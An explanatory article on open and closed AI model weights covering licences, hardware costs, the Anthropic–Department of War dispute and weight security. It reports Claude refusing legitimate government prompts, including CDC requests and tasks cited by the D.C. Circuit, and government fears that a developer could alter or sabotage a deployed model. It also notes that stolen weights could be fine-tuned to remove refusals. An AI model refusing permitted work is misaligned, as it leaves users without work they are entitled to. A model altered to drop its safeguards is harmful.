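# Open and closed AI models, and who controls the weights

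## What model weights are and how they are shared

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model responds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of billions or trillions of these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on that file. Anyone with a copy and computers powerful enough to run it can use the model, alter it or pass it on.

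OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published weights for anyone to download. A developer can also give the weights to a chosen partner under contract. The choice determines who can run the model, change it or switch it off.

### How training produces weights, and what people do with them

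A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. The last layer gives a score for every token that might come next. The program running the model picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

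At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. During training, the developer's computers run real text through the model and measure how far each prediction fell from the token that actually followed. They then work out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and move it a little that way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

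One such step achieves almost nothing, so developers repeat it an enormous number of times. Meta's model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) reports that the company used about 40 trillion tokens of text and images and 5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour) to set the model's 109 billion weights. Developers usually follow this with a shorter round of training on examples of good answers and of refusals. When training ends, the weights stay fixed.

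Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, but the computer running the model must have them in memory.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, for instance to make a general model better at reading contracts. It costs far less than the original training. A mid-2026 explainer, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, describes how a technique called LoRA can adapt a model in hours on a single high-end chip by training a small set of extra numbers instead of adjusting every weight. Anyone who wants to fine-tune a model needs either its weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

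Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, does not require access to the other model's weights. The distiller puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains a second model to imitate its answers. Others can therefore copy some of what a model learned even if its developer keeps the weights private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model partly in this way.

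### The range of release methods

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, places release options on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open source. Six positions on this spectrum matter in practice.

In the most closed arrangement, a developer keeps a model for its own staff. A more open option is to offer the model through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. These customers depend on the provider to keep the model running. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, as *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out.

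A developer that licenses its weights makes the file available to chosen parties under a contract without publishing it. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the best-known arrangement between a developer and a partner. Microsoft has licensed weights from its own MAI family of models to others.

The next category is models that anyone can download. Some have a licence that restricts who may use them or for what. Others have a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are standard software licences that allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, uses MIT. A fully open-source release also includes the training code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to rebuild the model.

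| Arrangement | Who can run it | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can copy it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, at will |
| API | Customers, by sending requests | The developer; customers see only outputs | The developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if one exists | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once |
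| Licensed weights | The developer and the licensee | Both, as far as the contract allows | The licensee, if the contract allows | The licensee, within the contract's limits | The developer, on the contract's terms and if the licensee complies |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Anyone the licence admits who has the computers | Anyone with the file, but usually not the data behind it | Anyone, within the licence | Anyone, within the licence | The developer can end a user's rights but cannot erase copies |
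| Open weights, permissive licence | Anyone with the computers | Anyone, but usually not the data behind it | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |
| Full open source | Anyone with the computers | Anyone, including code and data information | Anyone, including by retraining from scratch | Anyone | Nobody |

The biggest difference in the table is between licensed and published weights. A developer can shut down an API for everybody in an afternoon. Once the weights are published, the developer can take down the download page, but copies that people already have will keep working. When Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, the Llama files already on other people's machines were unaffected. The licence terms in the lower rows cover only what is legally permitted, and they don't physically prevent someone with the file from doing whatever their hardware allows.

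Six rows are still a simplification, and some legal scholars think a harmful one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that lawyers and officials took the open-or-closed question over from software, where openness mostly meant access to source code, and that it fits AI badly. They split an AI system into eight components:

- compute, meaning the hardware
- data
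- source code
- model weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of each conversation
- operational control and records
- the application layer, meaning the product built around the model
- the people who do the work

Each component can be more or less open independently of the rest. In their reading, US policy documents under both the Biden and Trump administrations reduced the question of openness to whether to release weights. They worry that this makes prohibition look like the natural alternative to free release, when a government could instead adjust the openness of one component at a time.

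Weights get so much attention because anyone with enough computing power can download published weights and have a working model. A published system prompt or training set is not enough for that.

### Why most downloadable models are not open source

Companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term has no single agreed definition, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). The paper treats the Open Source Initiative's definition as the influential reference point. The Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a version for AI in 2024.

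The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI starts from four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Permission to modify a system is of little use without the necessary materials, so the developer must also supply what the definition calls the preferred form for making modifications. This includes the parameters (the weights), the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system."

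*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires "data information", a compromise that does not make developers release every document they trained on. Its accompanying questions and answers sort training data into four classes. Developers must share data that can be freely shared. They must say where to find public data and where to get data that others can obtain, including for a fee. They must describe in detail any data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records.

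Critics of the compromise hold that anything short of full access undermines reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data and shut it out of fields like medicine. It adds that training data is not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data. That argument seems right for fine-tuning but weaker for auditing, because an outsider who has only a description of the unshareable data cannot check that description against the data.

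Most downloadable models fail even this softer test. When volunteers tried the definition on existing systems, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they had missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise, not a certification.

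A model can fail the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI because of its licence alone or because its developer discloses too little. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, was released with its weights, data and code, but its licence restricts use. The Initiative thinks it would probably pass under different legal terms. OpenAI's gpt-oss has an Apache licence, which the Initiative accepts for software, but Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, found minimal disclosure beyond the weights. The firm gave its top openness score, 89, to OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code.

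Lack of disclosure is the more common obstacle, and it has been getting worse. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The full definition requires more than disclosing something about the data, so the share of downloads going to truly open-source models must be smaller still. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model releases and classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible. The sample was hand-picked, so these proportions are not estimates for the wider market.

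### Llama's licence as an example of restricted openness

Llama fails on both data and licensing. The Llama 4 model card describes the training data only briefly, as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Meta keeps most of its control through the licence.

It begins generously. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the Llama 4 materials, and users own the modifications they make. To download the weights from Hugging Face a person must first give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation and accept the terms. Those terms then take several things back:

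- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them, at its sole discretion. The test looks only at the release date, so it catches companies that were already giants and spares one that grows past the line later.
- Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama".
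- Users must follow an acceptable use policy. In Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* the company withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both models released in April 2025 are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both. People in the EU may still use products that others build on them.
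- A user who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Meta may also terminate it for a breach, and the user must then delete the files.

The duty to delete is the closest thing Meta has to a recall, and it works only through the law. Meta has to learn of the breach and rely on the user to comply or on a court in California. That may be enough against a large company with a legal department, but it would do little against an anonymous user abroad.

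Before Llama 4 appeared, the Open Source Initiative condemned the Llama 3 licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It said they deny the freedom to use the model for any purpose, discriminate against users and restrict fields of endeavour, and it accused Meta of "open washing". The Llama 4 terms repeat these features.

Restrictions of this kind have since spread. In mid-2026 *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* described Llama as the only major open-weight family still using a custom licence, but in July Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model, with two special conditions. A business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Products with over 100 million monthly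 users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

Meta's threshold excludes a few very large rivals, while Moonshot's condition applies to the companies that rent out K3 to everyone else. Those companies matter because the model is so large.

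### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The space they occupy depends on how precisely the file records each number. At 4 bits a parameter takes half a byte, and at 16 bits, a common precision for training, it takes two bytes:

- 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes
- 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, a current top-end AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights alone would take five of these chips at 4 bits per weight (1,400 ÷ 288 = 4.9) or twenty at 16 bits (5,600 ÷ 288 = 19.4).

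The 4-bit figure is the relevant one. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot AI released the model in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and trained it to work at that precision from the fine-tuning stage onward. The download is 1.56 terabytes, a little larger than the calculated size. Part of the difference comes from MXFP4 itself, which adds one shared 8-bit scale for every 32 weights (*QATFactory*, 2026), bringing the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that stay at 16 bits, which NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* deployment guide lists separately. Holding the full 1.56 terabytes takes six Rubin chips.

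K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters on each token, because it routes the token to 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks called experts. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

Six chips would also leave little memory for keeping track of each conversation, so people who run K3 recommend using more. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, reports that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. SGLang's *Kimi K3* instructions, for a similar program, call for 32 of the older H100 chips or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement from the model's developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 accelerators for efficient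 service.

K3's weights fit on a single two-terabyte drive, but running the model requires at least one specialised server. Someone with an ordinary computer can download a complete copy of one of the most capable open-weight models but can do almost nothing with it. Smaller models need less hardware. For example, Llama 4 Scout, compressed to 4 bits, runs on one H100 GPU.

The hardware can be rented, which weakens the point but does not remove it. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) ran K3 on 32 of its own H100s, priced at $64 an hour, and had it answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. Renting them all year would cost about $560,000. The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for a single user, on newer chips and without its optional speed-up. That is about 425,000 tokens an hour, which would cost a little over $6 through Moonshot's own API, at $15 per million output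 tokens. Counting only output, one person renting the H100s would pay roughly ten times what Moonshot charges for the same answers. Renting makes sense only for someone who has many users to share the machines or a reason to keep their data away from Moonshot.

Most people who use K3 will therefore reach it through a host, much as they would a closed model, and the host can cut them off. But because the weights are public, they can choose between hosts. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot.

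## What control the holder of closed weights has

Unlike users of Kimi K3, customers of a closed model can switch hosts only if the developer has let another company offer the model, and that company has to follow the developer's conditions too. Otherwise, customers who leave the developer lose the model. How much power this gives the developer depends on whose computers run the model and how good the alternatives are.

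### The developer's powers and the customer's options

A developer can refuse to serve someone. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, from a statement defending its record on national security. A firm that loses access to Claude can still buy from a competitor or download an open-weight model.

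The developer also sets the price and the terms of use, and can vary both by customer. Anthropic's terms for the US military's suppliers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at "nominal cost" while it moved to other suppliers. Large customers can bargain over price and terms, but a small business generally has to accept the published ones or go elsewhere.

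Because API requests pass through the provider's servers, the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Amodei says Anthropic shut down attempts to use the model in cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. Such restrictions can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version. The CDC turned to Anthropic, which fixed the problem with the government and outside partners.

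A customer with enough influence can ask for a version of a model whose use the developer can't observe. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security agencies, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

Developers can change or retire a model that other people's products depend on, as Anthropic did when it removed two Claude models from its API in mid-2026. A government can also order a developer to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Customers can prepare by testing replacements early and building software that works with more than one supplier. The military was better protected than most customers because its copies of Claude stayed the same until someone installed a new model, and its staff and cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

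Finally, a developer can keep its strongest model to itself or share it with a few organisations. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Everyone else could ask to join, wait, or use a weaker model.

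Even the US government wanted access to Mythos. The California court cited news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. About seven weeks earlier, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, an order the court had since suspended.

### What Anthropic and the Department of War each demanded

Trump's order came out of a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) adopted Claude Gov in March 2025 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,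 and the Department did not treat those limits as a security risk before the dispute.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

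Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, on practical grounds. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He said the Department had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability.

The objection to domestic surveillance was a matter of principle. US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale, and that the law did not yet address this. So a promise to follow the law would not have resolved the objection.

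The Department held that the military decides how to use its tools, within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained more specifically that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic had raised the idea of exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but it sounded to Michael as if the company wanted a role in approving military operations.

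Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also threatening to treat Claude as essential to it.

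### What the government did

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would continue serving the Department for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours.

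Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went well beyond the law he was using. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that a designation could cover only the use of Claude in Department contracts, so a defence contractor could still use it in work for other customers. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower than Hegseth's post. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

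Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, punished it without a prior hearing and exceeded its powers under the first law. She also said the Department was free to choose another AI supplier.

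Her ruling contains unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can do once its model is running on someone else's systems. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the Department's prompts. Nor could Anthropic enforce its two prohibitions, because they existed only in the contract. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic might have "poisoned".

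So this arrangement was closer to licensed weights than to an API, and Anthropic had already given up most of the powers described above. It could still sue over a breach of contract, train refusals into the model before delivery, and decide whether to supply the next model.

The trained refusals were very important to the other court's decision. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority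 held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Lin had looked at similar incidents and given them little weight. The CDC had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of ..." as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

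The wording of the two laws may explain part of the split. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person". But the judges also differed over the facts. Lin's account of whether Anthropic could switch Claude off is hard to dispute, since the government stopped contesting it. The D.C. Circuit's concern about refusals is harder to dismiss, because a refusal trained into the weights works without any connection to the developer, and pre-deployment tests can't cover every request a commander might make.

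Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, because the Department would still face an unpredictable model. That worry applies to any large language model, not just Anthropic's. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

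### Where the dispute stands

Both rulings were in force after the September decision, so one designation was unlawful and the other valid. The practical result for the Department stayed much the same throughout. Even before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael had said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported.

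On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

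Meanwhile the Department was replacing Claude. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department would soon move its classified work off Anthropic too.

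The Department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Department had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude built into many systems, including Maven, the data platform that Palantir runs for the military. 정 puts the delay at about two months, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says it was more than a month. The Department needed over seven months from Trump's order to change suppliers.

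### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

Anthropic's refusal can be read as a check on the state. Legislatures move slowly, and the people whose records an agency might feed into an AI system have no say in the agency's contracts. If the law permits something that most of them would object to, a supplier that publicly refuses at least slows it down and prompts debate. The supplier may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. Supporters of open weights are warier of this power because it leaves important decisions to a few companies.

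The other reading is that a private company had tried to limit an elected government. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said that a company cannot expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and the next company to set conditions may have worse motives than Anthropic's.

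The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. They disagree about whether a company may keep conditions in force once the armed forces depend on its product, and how far the government may go in response. Before the deadline passed, Wildeford wrote in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the Pentagon had "a legitimate principle, and a terrible strategy for enforcing it". That seems about right, since the Department could have dropped the contract, and its case was weakest where it tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers.

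One company's refusal turned out to be a fairly weak check on the state. It delayed and inconvenienced the Department, but other developers were willing to supply it. A refusal would really constrain the government only if every capable developer joined in, and then the complaint about unelected companies would be much stronger.

### How secure the weights are

A developer has these powers only while it controls every copy of the weights. Someone who stole a copy could run the model without paying, being monitored or accepting any terms, and could fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

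Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues set out the problem for the research institute RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 routes of attack, which ranged from stolen passwords and software flaws to physical break-ins, tampered equipment, and bribing or threatening staff. They then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

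| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's 2024 study judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. For the near term, it recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for disloyal employees. The study predates models like Mythos, which Anthropic at first shared only with chosen partners because it considered the model so useful for cybersecurity. Such models can help defenders find flaws and could help attackers do the same, so the study's estimates are best read as describing 2024 rather than the present.

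A hacker can break into an AI company without getting its weights. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details from staff discussions about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds and stores its models. Stolen messages can reveal research ideas or help with a later attack, but they don't give anyone a working model.

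The size of the weights makes them a little harder to steal. Copying 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, takes about 35 hours over a 100-megabit connection, which gives a security team time to notice. Over a 10-gigabit connection it takes about 21 minutes, so the protection depends on the developer limiting how fast data can leave its network.

Sharing weights under contract creates another way for them to leak. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with an early-access copy had leaked it.

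## What rights Microsoft has to OpenAI's models

Over several deals since 2019, Microsoft has acquired broad rights to OpenAI's technology in return for about $13 billion of investment and the use of Azure, its cloud computing service. Under terms the companies announced in April 2026, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI may license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider.

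Microsoft licenses OpenAI's technology, rents computers to it, owns part of it and takes a share of its revenue. Each arrangement has its own terms, which the companies have changed at different times. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept its licence and its shares.

The companies have described most of the terms in short announcements. The original 36-page contract from 2019 became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). The case also revealed testimony from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and internal documents. Some of the best-known numbers come only from press reports.

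### The deals from 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work better than people. OpenAI (2019) explained in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI* that it needed a lot of money for computing power, but building a product would change its focus. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

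Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". By that account, Microsoft had the first chance to buy a license but could not demand a particular model.

In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model (Microsoft, 2020). In its own announcement, OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and stressed that customers could keep using GPT-3 through its API.

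Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more concrete in a text message to Musk that October. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote, adding that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself. The message is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A usable copy of GPT-3 must include its weights, so Microsoft had licensed the weights and not just API access.

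The next deal, in March 2021, was for up to $2 billion. The companies did not disclose it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a larger investment that included another $10 billion, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire.

Nadella testified in May 2026 that each of the three investments came with rights to technology. The Piedmont Exedra reported that the deals together gave Microsoft OpenAI's "know-how", an exclusive licence to build commercial products from its technology, and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. It did not specify which deal granted which right.

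In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared its largest investment in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system that Microsoft was free to sell to IBM's competitors, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the court that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development" to OpenAI, so he wanted access to the results and a chance to build up Microsoft's own knowledge.

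The table below shows how each right stood after each deal. "Not announced" means the companies did not announce the term at the time, though the contracts may well cover it. Rights that Nadella described without a date appear under 2023, the year of the last of the three investments.

| Right | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Some pre-AGI technology | GPT-3 | Pre-AGI technology | Pre-AGI technology | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
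| Weights and code | Not announced | A copy of GPT-3 | Not announced | Not announced | Yes, with a shorter term for internal models | Not announced separately |
| Research methods | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | "Know-how" | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not announced |
| Exclusivity | Preferred partner | Exclusive for GPT-3 | Not announced | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
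| Cloud hosting | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only | APIs on Azure, with an exception; other products on any cloud | Azure first, but any cloud allowed |
| Embedded staff | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | 20 people | Not announced | Not announced |
| Major decisions | Effective veto | Effective veto | Effective veto | Effective veto | Not announced | Not announced |
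| Revenue share | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Equity | $1 billion, capped returns | No change | Up to $2 billion more | $10 billion more | About 27%, no cap | Still a major shareholder |

### Models, weights and research methods

The October 2025 agreement gives the clearest public account of what Microsoft may use. OpenAI renegotiated Microsoft's rights while turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) gives different end dates for Microsoft's rights to finished models and its rights to the research behind them.

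Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They include models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but no longer include OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research IP end sooner, when a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. The companies define research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". It also includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only".

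The companies wrote in the same announcement that research IP "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" or anything related to data centre hardware and software, and that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

Microsoft can run and adapt a model that OpenAI releases because it has rights to the model's design, its weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. The confidential methods presumably include how OpenAI selects training data and gets very large training runs to work. When Microsoft's rights to those methods end, it can keep using the models it has licensed but will have to find its own way of training better ones.

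The words "Beyond that" create an exception for internal models. A model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff counts as research IP, so its weights seem to fall under the earlier deadline. Until that deadline, Microsoft has rights even to models that OpenAI has not released. The companies did not explain what happens if OpenAI uses a model internally and later puts it on sale. The most natural reading is that the model then comes under the longer licence.

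Some press coverage got this wrong. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that Microsoft's rights to weights, architecture and code would end when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, but that deadline applies to research methods. Under the companies' own wording, Microsoft would have kept the weights of every released model after a declaration of AGI in 2027.

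Microsoft's earlier contract barred it from developing AGI on its own with OpenAI's research, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The October 2025 agreement lets it pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models are subject to limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits but described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

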